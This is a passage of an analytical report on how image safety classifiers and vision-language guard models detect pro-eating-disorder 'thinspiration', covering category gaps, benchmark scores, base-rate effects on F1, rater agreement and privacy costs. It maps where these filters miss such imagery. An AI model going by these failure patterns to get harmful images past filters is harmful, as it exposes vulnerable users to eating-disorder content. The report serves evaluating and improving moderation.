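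PerspectiveVision, the guard model that Qu and colleagues built, may have been trained on some images related to eating disorders. Its definition of self-harm comes from OpenAI's 2022 policy and includes eating disorders. The researchers collected images by searching with keywords from their definitions and with examples suggested by a language model, which put "anorexia or eating disorders" under "shocking" instead of self-harm. Both searches could have found images related to eating disorders, but the published figures don't include a separate count of them. The dataset has 185 unsafe self-harm images, and the team used 80% of the whole dataset for training.

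Two later models were designed to follow changing policies more closely. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on ten categories, including self-harm, and designed it to accept new categories in its instructions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeGuard-VL, which is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to describe harmful content from about 100,000 web images. In the second, it applies written policies to LlavaGuard's training images and receives a reward for each correct verdict. If those images leave out eating disorders, the second stage doesn't cover them either.

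Piao and colleagues found that ordinary vision-language models often describe harmful images vaguely, so in the first stage they used a second model to add the missing details to the captions. The same problem could easily affect thinspiration. A caption for the beach photo might mention a young woman by the sea without saying that she looks emaciated.

| Filter | Are eating disorders in its categories? | What it might detect in the beach photo |
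|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | No | A resemblance to nudity |
| NudeNet | No | Bare skin |
| LAION's detector | No | Sexual content |
| Q16 | No | A resemblance to images rated immoral |
| MultiHeaded | No | A shocking appearance, if the emaciation is extreme |
| ShieldGemma 2 | No | Encouragement of dangerous activity |
| LlavaGuard | No, only self-harm in general | Romanticised self-harm |
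| Llama Guard 3 Vision and 4 | Yes, within self-harm | Disordered eating, especially if the user's request mentions it |
| PerspectiveVision | Yes, within self-harm | Signs of an eating disorder |
| SafeVision | No separate category | Self-harm, or a new category that a developer adds |
| SafeGuard-VL | Depends on the policy supplied | Whatever the policy describes |

None of the published descriptions lists a separate training label for eating-disorder images. Some training sets may well contain such images, but outsiders can't tell how many or what they show.

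### Three gaps in coverage

The simplest gap is a missing category. NudeNet can only label an image "nude" or "safe", so the correct label for the beach photo is "safe". Lowering the threshold would block more swimwear and bare skin without making the filter better at recognising thinspiration. Its developers would need to add a category for thinspiration and retrain the filter.

A filter can also have a suitable category but no relevant training examples. Qu and colleagues count self-harm among the harms Q16 covers, because its definition of immoral content includes harm in general. But Q16 was trained on SMID, which has few self-harm images of any kind. Llama Guard might have the same problem with disordered eating, despite naming it. If a model's self-harm training images mostly show wounds, it will probably learn to detect wounds. Fixing this requires collecting and labeling images of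 the missing kind, because renaming the category wouldn't change what the model has learned.

Finally, a training set may include images of eating disorders but show only the most graphic cases. Someone who searches for "anorexia" to collect examples of shocking content will tend to find severely emaciated bodies. A filter trained on those pictures might catch similar images but still pass the beach photo.

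Automatic data cleaning can worsen the shortage of subtle images in training data. Xu and colleagues used four vision-language models to check whether each candidate image belonged to a harm category, and kept only the images that all four classified as belonging. If each model recognised 95% of graphic images and 60% of subtle ones, and their errors were independent, this process would keep about 81% of the graphic images (0.95⁴) but only 13% of the subtle ones (0.6⁴). Real models often make the same mistakes, so the difference would probably be smaller, but the cleaned dataset would still contain too few subtle images.

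### Would a better written policy be enough?

A developer could give a guard model a detailed policy on eating disorders, which seems like an easy solution. Ofcom's examples of harmful and acceptable images would be a good starting point for the policy.

Some evidence suggests that clearer instructions help. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, scored about 0.1 higher on F1 when given written definitions of unsafe content than when only asked whether an image was safe. Writing definitions also takes much less work than building a new training set.

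But giving a model a different policy can have little effect on its answers. Helff and colleagues gave ImageGuard, another guard model, two very different policies and got similar results. LlavaGuard adapted better, though the only policy changes in its training were removals of rules. The researchers took images that broke a rule, declared that category acceptable and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also switched off categories unrelated to the image. Dropping a rule is easier for a model than applying one about a harm that was never labelled in its training data.

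Piao and colleagues tested adaptation more directly with five policies, ranging from extremely permissive to extremely strict. When they fine-tuned a model on the most permissive policy with ordinary supervised training, it classified every image as safe under all five. Their method avoided this, but its best version averaged 49.4 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model they started from. Some of the policies were deliberately strange, such as one banning pictures of people kissing, so a sensible rule about eating disorders might be easier to follow. The models were also fairly small, and a company could use a more capable one.

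These experiments don't report results for an eating-disorder policy, so we can only guess how much a better-worded policy would help. ShieldGemma 2 accepts custom policies, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it specifically for only its three standard ones. They also say it isn't designed to detect harm that arises from the combination of a picture and text written across it, so it could miss thinspiration with a slogan.

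Even a model that applies policies well may need the user's request as input to judge what a picture is for. Llama Guard is built to process conversations, but ShieldGemma 2 isn't.

Better training examples could help too, but they would need careful design. To test whether models detect small differences, Piao and colleagues used an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. The beach photo has no such object. Making the woman heavier and labelling the new version "safe" could teach a model that thin bodies are unsafe, and it would then block pictures of naturally thin people. It would be better to keep her body the same and change the presentation, for example by turning the holiday pose into a medical illustration.

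## What the benchmarks measure, and what they leave out

A filter's categories and training images suggest what it will miss, but only a test can show how much. Researchers have published many benchmarks for image filters, but as of December 2026, none appears to score pro-eating-disorder imagery separately. The closest measurements are for self-harm, the category where benchmarks usually put eating disorders if they include them.

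### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench in 2024 around the 11 categories of OpenAI's 2022 content policy. They ran 158 search terms on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third settled disagreements. After they discarded the unusable images, 10,146 remained.

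They then tested eight filters: five older classifiers and three vision-language models, namely GPT-4V and the openly available LLaVA and InstructBLIP. These are the F1 scores for two of the categories:

| Filter | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.590 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | Not covered |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.590 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.333 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | Not covered |
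| LAION's detector | 0.738 | Not covered |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | Not covered |
| Q16 | Not covered | 0.483 |

The researchers labeled a category "not covered" when they judged, from a filter's documentation and training data, that its developers hadn't designed it for that category. Half of the filters don't cover self-harm. The four self-harm scores in the paper's table average 0.499, though the text gives the average as below 0.6 in one place and below 0.5 in another.

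It's unclear how much eating-disorder imagery the self-harm scores cover. Anorexia was among the search terms for "shocking", while the terms that a language model added for self-harm were mostly visible acts such as nail-biting and hair-pulling. When an image fitted several categories, the researchers recorded the main one. A picture of a severely emaciated body may therefore count towards the "shocking" score, on which GPT-4V reached 0.839. The benchmark may also label a picture of a slim, smiling person as safe, and then count it as correct when a filter lets the picture through.

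The scoring also does not account for why a filter flags or passes an image. A filter that flagged a thinspiration picture only because it showed bare skin would be marked correct.

Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision, their own guard model, on a second, outside collection of self-harm images, with 50 of scars and 544 of hanging. PerspectiveVision scored 0.948, and GPT-4V scored 0.924, far above its 0.590 on UnsafeBench. These scores don't measure how well either model detects eating-disorder imagery. The collection also seems to have contained no safe images, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1.

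### Why the F1 gap proves less than it seems to

GPT-4V's scores of 0.847 and 0.590 make it look much worse at detecting self-harm than sexual content. However, the two sets of images have very different base rates. In the sexual set, 683 of 1,054 images were unsafe (65%), compared with 185 of 994 in the self-harm set (19%). F1 depends on that share as well as on the filter:

F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

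Here r is recall, p is the base rate, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe images that the filter wrongly flags.

In the sexual set, a filter with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate would catch about 546 of the 683 unsafe images and wrongly flag about 74 of the 371 safe ones, giving an F1 score of 0.84. With the same rates in the self-harm set, it would catch 148 of 185 unsafe images and wrongly flag about 162 of 809 safe ones, giving an F1 score of 0.60. The gap between these scores is almost as large as GPT-4V's, even though the filter is equally good at both tasks.

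This doesn't show that GPT-4V is equally good at both. A score of 0.59 on the self-harm set could come from a filter with 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of about 4%, or from one with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 29%. The first would miss ten times as many harmful images as the second.

In the hate category, for which Qu and colleagues published both error rates, GPT-4V caught about 86% of hateful images and Q16 only 69%. But Q16 had the higher F1 score, 0.533 against 0.423, because GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16.

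A weak filter can also score well when a high share of the test images are harmful. Flagging every image in the sexual set would score 0.786, slightly more than the Stable Diffusion checker and much more than NudeNet. Flagging every image in the self-harm set would score only 0.314, slightly less than InstructBLIP. The sexual-content scores are therefore less impressive than they look, and the self-harm scores don't show whether the filters miss harmful images or flag too many harmless ones.

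Precision suffers even more at the lower base rates likely in deployment. This table compares the same filter with a stricter one that has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Share of images that are unsafe | Precision with 20% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (UnsafeBench, sexual) | 88% | 99% |
| 19% (UnsafeBench, self-harm) | 48% | 95% |
| 1% | 4% | 45% |
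| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |

If 0.1% of images were harmful, even the stricter filter would block about 12 harmless pictures for every harmful one. At OpenAI's reported volume of 4 billion images a week, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 40 million. If a company raised its threshold to avoid this, subtle harmful images would probably be among the first to get through, because they tend to get lower scores.

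Newer models can also raise many false alarms. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of guard models that handle several kinds of media, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of harmless inputs deliberately worded to resemble known attacks. The rate in ordinary use should be lower.

### Results for newer models

Piao and colleagues published category scores on UnsafeBench for newer models, including QwenGuard, a guard model from the LlavaGuard project, and their own SafeGuard-VL. They gave the models OpenAI's content policy as instructions.

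| Model | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.890 | 0.552 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0.819 | 0.279 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.729 | 0.150 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.512 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard | 0.446 | 0.235 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.355 | 0.553 |

Two of these models scored higher on self-harm than on sexual content, even though self-harm's lower base rate makes a high score harder to get, so filters aren't always worse at self-harm. But progress has been slow, with the best self-harm score here almost the same as GPT-4V's in 2024. ShieldGemma 2 scored about half what it would have by flagging every image, assuming the test kept the full dataset's proportions.

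Larger general-purpose models may do better, but few comparable results exist. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested eight such models on real cases from four fields, including construction and online platforms. The models outside the Gemini family did reasonably well on construction safety but had much lower recall on platform content.

One recent benchmark does have an explicit rule about thinspiration. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, which contains 2,000 test questions about 265 images. Each question pairs an image with seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the model has to decide whether the image breaks any of them. One of the image labels records whether a picture, or text within it, promotes disordered eating, extreme thinness or thinspiration as desirable. Four of the five test policies on violence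 and self-harm ban such pictures, though one of the four makes an exception for fiction. The fifth, written for adult-only platforms, allows them.

Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 score of 0.706 on the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.578 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.398, while people scored 0.901. These averages cover every type of risk. The category scores don't isolate eating disorders either, because they group eating disorders with violence, hate, terrorism and other self-harm.

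The labels also have problems. Three vision-language models voted on each attribute, so if at least two missed a subtle thinspiration picture, the benchmark would record it as harmless. The catalogue lists 13 attributes for the violence and self-harm category, but the paper's summary gives 12. The reported total of 475,569 voting decisions on 8,973 images is exactly 53 per image, which also fits 12 attributes in that category. One attribute may therefore never have received labels, and it could be the one for eating disorders.

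### Harm that isn't visible in the picture

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that resembles thinspiration. The paper calls it functional visual harm, meaning the risk from what an image enables rather than what it depicts. The examples include diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow and posters that promote unsafe medical advice.

In a test on 500 harmful images from current generators and 200 harmless ones in the same formats, LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of the harmful images, ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6% and ImageGuard caught 20.4%. ShieldGemma 2 also flagged 5.5% of the harmless images, so it did no better than chance. The best dedicated filter, Shieldstral, caught 44% of the harmful images. GPT-5.4, given a general safety policy, caught 62.6%.

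Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the picture and 43% when also given the user's request. This supports giving a thinspiration filter both the request and the picture.

More specific questions also helped. Recall rose to 90.8% when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 separately about the content, the harm and how the image contributed to it, with an exception for harmless contexts. They had built the benchmark around the same five types of harmful function that the questions covered, so 90.8% is probably close to a best case. The results may also not apply to thinspiration, because the test images relied heavily on text and layout, none of the ten risk domains names eating disorders, and a photograph of a thin person contains far fewer clues.

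### How omissions spread

Benchmark developers reuse each other's work, so gaps in one benchmark spread to others. Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench from LlavaGuard's test images, and LlavaGuard's self-harm policy doesn't mention eating disorders. *ProGuard* (2025) describes the self-harm category with five alternative phrases, including suicide and self-injury but not eating disorders. *T2ISafety* (2025) evaluates its filter on UnsafeBench and on SMID, the collection used to train Q16.

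Newly collected tests often have the same gap. Xu and colleagues assembled and hand-labelled 2,863 images, most of them AI-generated. Their 15 categories include "Self Harm", "Shocking" and three that concern nudity or sexual anatomy, but none covers eating disorders. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests moderation on the social network Bluesky. Its self-harm label mentions graphic images, glorifying discussions and triggering stories, but not disordered eating.

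Automatic labelling can remove subtle images from test sets, just as it can from training data. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two OpenAI models label each image separately and discarded any image on which the models disagreed. A filter could do well on the remaining images and still struggle with those that people find hard to judge.

Researchers also use filters to grade image generators. Qu and colleagues describe a common method that counts a generated image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Across the categories the two filters cover, this method had an F1 score of 0.665. If a generator produced thinspiration that neither filter recognised, this method would count the images as safe, making the generator seem safer than it was.

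Some researchers have begun to replace these tools. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used a vision-language model that checks for ten categories, including self-harm. The choice of grader can make a large difference. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images and agreed on a final verdict for each. The Stable Diffusion checker matched 59.0% of those verdicts, and the best of the three tools tested matched 89.2%.

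There seems to be no published figure for how much thinspiration these filters miss. The claim that they miss a large share is an inference from their measured low scores on self-harm and functional harm, and from their design.

### Photographs and generated images

Output classifiers check generated images, but many learned mainly from photographs. Qu and colleagues tested how well classifiers detect sexual content in web images and in generated ones. The F1 score of the Stable Diffusion checker fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on generated ones, and that of LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678. The generated set also had a smaller share of unsafe images (61% instead of 69%), which lowers F1, but this difference would reduce the score of the hypothetical 80% recall filter only from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the decline therefore probably came from the classifiers performing worse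 on generated images.

For self-harm, the pattern seems to reverse. All four filters scored higher on generated images, with GPT-4V rising from 0.557 to 0.613 and LLaVA from 0.451 to 0.663. But the share of unsafe images also rose, from 14% to 24%, which alone would raise the hypothetical filter's score from 0.53 to 0.65. Only LLaVA improved by more than that, so the other filters' gains may reflect the higher share of unsafe images.

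The generated images were noisier and more complex than the web images, and more of the misclassified ones looked like paintings or combined several pictures in a grid. To test whether style and layout caused the errors, the researchers took realistic sexual and violent images that the filters had classified correctly. They used an image generator to make these images look increasingly like oil paintings, and separately rearranged them into grids. After they removed versions whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The filters generally made more mistakes as the artistic style became stronger and as the grids became larger.

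The grid result could matter for before-and-after pictures, which also combine images in one frame. However, the experiment didn't include any, and a pair is simpler than the grids of four to sixteen panels it used.

Training on generated images seems to help. PerspectiveVision, which was trained on many of them, scored 0.844 on UnsafeBench's test set, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V, but it had the advantage of training on images from the same collection. Most of Lexica's images came from Stable Diffusion, and current generators produce much more realistic pictures. The difference between photographs and generated images may have since narrowed, or changed in ways that an older test can't detect.

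### What a valid test would need

A useful test set would contain enough pictures of each main type of pro-eating-disorder imagery, including types that don't show a thin body. If a filter catches 80% of 20 pictures, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 points for 200 pictures. Qu and colleagues set aside a fifth of UnsafeBench for testing, which would contain only about 37 unsafe self-harm images of all kinds.

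The test would need even more harmless pictures, including naturally thin people, athletes, medical illustrations, news photographs and people in recovery. Several filters in FVH-Bench raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless pictures with no false alarms. The results should give recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each type of image and at several thresholds, so that a company can work out what to expect at its own base rate.

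The pictures should come from several current generators, with some photographs for comparison. Labelled collections of pro-eating-disorder material already exist, but they consist of social media posts. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) cites two from TikTok, EDTok and EDTT. They could help researchers decide what to include, though videos have speech, captions and music that generated pictures lack.

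People with clinical knowledge should help label the pictures, because even specialists may disagree about them. For *BigTokDetect* (2025), clinicians labelled TikTok videos that promote "bigorexia", a preoccupation with being too small or not muscular enough. The test should keep the disputed pictures and report the disagreement.

Tests of chatbots offer a model for the rest of the design. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder community to three language models. They asked each question first with no information about the user and then with 16 short biographies that varied the user's race, gender and body size. They rated the answers as low, medium or high risk on seven dimensions, including thinspiration, based on their likely effect on a vulnerable person. Explicit signs that the user had an eating disorder made the answers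 safer, and body size produced the largest differences between groups.

An image test could use the same method by showing a filter the same picture with no request, with a harmless request and with a request for thinspiration, to check whether the request's purpose affects the filter's decision. It could also keep the pose and setting fixed and vary the person's size, gender or ethnicity, to check whether the filter is reacting to the presentation or only to a thin body.

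A benchmark of pro-eating-disorder images would itself be a large set of thinspiration, so its developers couldn't safely post it online. Qu and colleagues share UnsafeBench only on request and for research, and Zhu and colleagues plan to make people apply for access to their sensitive prompts and images. A hospital or regulator could go further by keeping the images on its own computers and running companies' filters there, so nobody else would need a copy.

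## Do people agree on which images are pro-eating-disorder?

Filters learn from images that people have labelled, and researchers score filters against similar labels. If the labellers disagree, the filter learns from contradictory examples and its test score becomes hard to interpret. Studies so far suggest that people agree well about what a picture of a body shows, such as protruding ribs, but less about whether the picture promotes an eating disorder, which often depends on the text around it.

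### What the pictures show

In a content analysis, researchers write a list of features, called a codebook, and check every image for each one. Ghaznavi and Taylor did this for thinspiration in 2015. According to Talbot and colleagues, the pair found that the images tended to show extremely thin, bony women in few clothes, often in a sexually suggestive way. A nudity filter might therefore catch some thinspiration.

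Talbot and colleagues built on that codebook to compare thinspiration with bonespiration and fitspiration. They collected 999 images by hashtag in 2015, then dropped those that showed men or no body, which left 734. They shuffled the images because a coder who had just seen many extremely thin bodies might judge the next one to be larger than it was. A second person coded a tenth of the sample to check the results.

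The two coders agreed closely. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.72 for some muscles to 0.92 for hip bones. But the three types of image overlapped heavily:

| Feature | Fitspiration | Thinspiration | Bonespiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin body | 81.1% | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| Muscular body | 46.2% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
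| Protruding hip bones | 9.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Protruding ribs | 11.6% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Protruding collarbones | 15.9% | 16.0% | 21.7% |
| Less than half the body shown | 33.9% | 49.8% | 53.6% |

A filter that blocked every image of a thin body in this sample would catch 95% of the thinspiration, but it would also block 81% of the fitspiration. A filter that blocked only images showing protruding ribs would catch 16% of the thinspiration and still block 12% of the fitspiration.

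The coders also never had to decide which images were thinspiration, because the images were already classified by hashtag. People can agree that a woman's ribs are visible in a picture but disagree about whether it encourages starvation.

### Whether a picture promotes an eating disorder

In *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2017), Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues examined whether raters agreed on which posts might break the blogging site Tumblr's ban on content urging people to embrace eating disorders. Three of the researchers, all with experience studying pro-eating-disorder communities, rated 250 posts using the image, tags, caption and username. They discussed their differences and wrote a rulebook with three ratings: potential violation, acceptable but hard to judge, and clearly acceptable. They then rated 50 new posts, and their agreement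 was 0.7 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rating pairs that match, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The published counts are enough to calculate kappa for a simpler question, whether a post breaks the rules. All three raters called 8 of the 50 posts violations, two did so for 5 posts, one for 2, and none for the other 35. In each of the 7 split posts, one of the three pairs of raters agreed, so P is (43 + 7/3) / 50, or 0.907. The raters chose "violation" 24% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.24² + 0.76², or 0.635. Kappa is then 0.74.

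That is usually considered good agreement, but the raters all agreed on only 8 of the 15 posts that anyone thought broke the rules. Most of the agreement came from posts that nobody objected to. These raters were also specialists who had written the rulebook together and could read the text. UnsafeBench's labellers, who covered many kinds of harm, reached only 0.47.

High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is good. Under the rulebook, glorifying protruding bones was a violation, but general thinspiration was clearly acceptable. So two raters could agree that a thinspiration picture should stay up, even if a clinician would consider it harmful.

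Clinical criteria don't remove every dispute. In *EDTT*, Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury selected 120 TikTok videos that reflected symptoms from a standard clinical interview, then labelled them through discussion. They dropped nine because they couldn't reach a consensus. Disagreement would probably be more common in an unscreened sample, since they had already screened these videos for signs of eating disorders.

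Some of the disagreement is about how images affect different viewers. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) spoke to 12 professionals and 18 people who had experienced an eating disorder, all recruited in Australia. One professional said different people might rate the same post red, amber or green. Another said such content "wouldn't be harmful for everybody". Before-and-after comparisons drew strong criticism, but opinions on recovery content were mixed. Some participants worried that hospital pictures would lead viewers to compare symptoms or conclude that they weren't ill enough to need help.

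### Who does the labelling

A company could get different labels for the same images by hiring different people. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited 637 raters spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each image received about 32 responses. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

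Overall agreement was just 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that earlier labellers disagreed about. Agreement would probably be higher for a random selection of generated images.

A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. The first two gaps shrank when people judged harm to others. These differences are real but small, which suggests that much of the disagreement was between people from the same group. Hiring a more balanced team would make the labels more representative but not much more consistent.

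DIVE covers sexual, violent and biased images, so it doesn't show how people disagree about thinspiration. It also doesn't group raters by body size or experience of eating disorders, which may matter more for this kind of image than age or gender.

### What text adds to pixels

Chancellor and colleagues used their ratings to train a classifier on both images and tags. One neural network summarised each photograph as 128 numbers. Another model represented each tag as 128 numbers, based on which tags tend to appear together, and averaged these across each post's tags. A final network used both lists to estimate the probability that the post broke Tumblr's rules. The researchers drew on about 877,000 posts with eating-disorder tags, of which they rated 5,960 by hand. They tested the classifier on 569 posts that Tumblr's moderators had removed and 4,090 acceptable ones.

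A simpler type of model did better with both inputs, scoring 0.59 on F1, than with either one alone (0.33 and 0.45). The best neural network reached an F1 of 0.65, with a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.52. Its accuracy was 89%, only one point higher than a filter that flagged nothing would have scored on the same posts.

The benefit of the tags may be exaggerated. The researchers found the harmful posts by searching for 31 tags, and they excluded those same tags when collecting most of the acceptable posts. The model could therefore distinguish many harmful posts from acceptable ones by spotting a tag from the search list, without learning what the posts meant.

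The classifier's mistakes also suggest that it learned a photographic style. It gave a 0.99 probability of a violation to a black-and-white picture of a slim midriff that Tumblr had left up. It missed a colour photograph that showed a person's whole body and face, with a slogan across it encouraging starvation. Most of the harmful training images were black and white and showed no face, and the model couldn't read text inside a picture. Current vision-language models can, so that failure should be easier to avoid.

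In *Characterizing the Visual Social Media Environment of Eating Disorders*, Counts, Manning and Pless tried to identify pro-eating-disorder content from images alone. They used hashtags as labels and first trained a network to separate pro-eating-disorder images from ordinary pictures such as selfies and outfit photos. On a harder test with fashion, ballet, yoga and lingerie photography, it recognised 89% of the images from pro-eating-disorder sites but wrongly flagged 63% of the others. They then added tens of thousands of similar-looking harmless pictures to the training data. The new version made far fewer false alarms and was 78% accurate on a separate set in which about half the images were pro-eating-disorder.

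Even so, the model flagged a site of lingerie photographs that included many plus-size women, apparently because it associated bare skin with eating disorders. It also missed many pictures of a man with anorexia, whose casual selfies looked nothing like the posed pictures of women in the training set. Counts and colleagues concluded that nobody can know whether an image is pro-eating-disorder without the full context.

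A later model that combined images and text did much better. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) reports 95.9% accuracy at sorting posts into pro-eating-disorder, pro-recovery and unrelated. We can't attribute the whole improvement over 78% to text, because the models, posts and categories all differed. This dataset also came from hashtag searches, so it may have contained mostly clear examples. For TikTok videos about muscularity, *BigTokDetect* found that combining several kinds of input improved performance by 5 to 15 percent, but the video itself was the most informative input.

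Software may misinterpret a post even when it has the text. Winecoff and Klyman cite a 2025 study by Nova and colleagues as evidence that automated tools often misjudge the sentiment, or emotional tone, of thinspiration when compared with expert judgement. A tool that makes this mistake may still recognise thinspiration, but it could easily classify a cheerful post about weight loss as positive when a clinician would find it worrying.

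### The limit of a filter that sees only pixels

Suppose a filter gives 100 pictures the same score, but people use 30 of them as thinspiration and 70 as fashion or recovery pictures. The filter has to block all of them or none. Blocking all of them stops 70 harmless pictures, and blocking none lets 30 harmful ones through, so the filter makes at least 30 errors. Blocking a random half would be worse than blocking none, with about 15 misses and 35 false alarms.

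If p is the share of harmful pictures in a group of look-alikes, the lowest possible error rate for that group is:

minimum error rate = min(p, 1 − p)

More training data can't reduce this error unless it teaches the filter to notice a visible difference that divides the group.

A company may decide that a miss is worse than a false alarm. In this example, blocking all 100 pictures becomes the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad. If only 1 of the 100 pictures were thinspiration, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Most pictures of slim people are presumably harmless, so even a well-trained filter may let through thinspiration that resembles them.

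Nobody seems to have measured how much thinspiration falls into such mixed groups. The 78% accuracy that Counts and colleagues reported isn't an estimate of the limit, because hashtags mislabel some images and a better network might find differences that theirs missed. But almost all pictures that combine an emaciated body with a slogan praising starvation are harmful, so a filter could block them with few errors.

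The limit matters most when a policy counts a picture as pro-eating-disorder only if someone uses it to encourage disordered eating, and less under guidance like Ofcom's, which also covers inadvertent promotion.

### Adding context, and the cost to privacy

Context can distinguish pictures that look the same. If a filter used the user's request to correctly flag 24 of the 30 thinspiration pictures, and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 70, it would make 13 errors instead of 30. An image generator already has the request, so passing it to the output classifier intrudes little further on the user's privacy. But users can leave their purpose out of the request. A caption would often reveal more, but the generator's filter runs before anyone has written one.

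A user's history could reveal a pattern that a single request doesn't. Counts and colleagues tested a version of this idea by applying their first classifier to whole blogs. It flagged 73% to 89% of the images on four pro-eating-disorder blogs, 53% on a fitness blog and 4% to 21% on five unrelated ones. This was an easy test, because the unrelated blogs covered subjects like luxury cars and comic art, but many uncertain judgements about images can still combine into a fairly clear judgement about an account.

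An image generator could similarly notice when someone keeps asking for the same body to be made thinner. The company would then infer a possible illness from private activity. It could be wrong, and even a correct inference could be exposed in a data leak. People who know a company is watching for signs of illness may also hide their difficulties. A company could reduce these risks by considering only the current conversation and deleting the assessment afterwards, though it would then miss patterns that develop over weeks.

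The public version of *EDTT Dataset* leaves out captions, transcripts and on-screen text, in line with TikTok's terms for researchers. This protects the people who posted the videos, but it leaves other teams without much of the context they would need to check the labels.

### When filters remove recovery posts

The 70 harmless pictures in the example matter too, especially when they come from people trying to recover. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing people with eating disorders online and interviewing them about moderation. According to Winecoff and Klyman, people whose posts were taken down felt erased. This kind of research can show how a removal affects someone, but not what share of removals are mistaken.

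A person may lose less when a generator refuses to make a picture than when something they wrote is deleted, but the refusal could still stop them from illustrating their own recovery. Exempting everything described as recovery wouldn't solve the problem, because Shrestha and colleagues heard mixed views about such content.

Classifier tests may underestimate this harm. Chancellor and colleagues excluded posts with recovery tags from their main collection because they thought such posts were unlikely to break the rules. We can therefore infer little from their precision of 0.52 about how often the classifier would block someone in recovery.

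### Why labels differ, and what would help

Some disagreement is just carelessness. A tired rater may overlook a slogan or click the wrong button. Showing raters some images twice would reveal how often they contradict themselves, and a company could then shorten shifts or add a second check. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks to identify unreliable raters and excluded them from the main results.

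Careful raters will still disagree if the rule is vague. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard (2018) asks when a body becomes "too bony", whether posting a picture is enough to count as promotion, and whether we would judge the same picture differently if it showed a man. Raters can't answer these questions from a ban on "promoting eating disorders" alone. A rulebook with examples would help. Chancellor and colleagues wrote one, but they don't report how well their raters agreed beforehand, so we can't tell how much it improved agreement.

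Raters also need to recognize the references in an image. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* proposes pairing clinicians with people who know the current references in pro-eating-disorder communities. Pictures of Korean pop stars, for example, were less common in pro-eating-disorder material before the early 2020s. Raters couldn't learn from a 2017 rulebook or training set why such a picture might matter, so both need regular updates.

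Other disagreements will remain even with good rules and careful work, because people differ over how much risk to vulnerable viewers justifies restricting everyone else. Pressing raters to agree would only hide these differences. A majority vote also hides them, because it gives an image that three of five raters consider harmful the same label as one that all five do. It would be better to keep the individual votes and let companies choose a threshold openly.

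One of the professionals interviewed by Shrestha and colleagues suggested separating content that harms everyone from content that mainly harms people at risk. An image generator could block the first kind for all users and offer an optional setting that also blocks the second. Users could then protect themselves without the company having to guess who is ill. However, people who don't recognise their illness, or who are looking for thinspiration, probably wouldn't turn the setting on.

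## Can a filter measure thinness?

At least two moderation services sell detectors for very thin bodies, which could help if filters miss pro-eating-disorder images because nobody built them to look for thinness. But detecting severe emaciation addresses only part of the problem, and measuring body size doesn't capture how a picture presents the body.

### Labels for emaciated bodies

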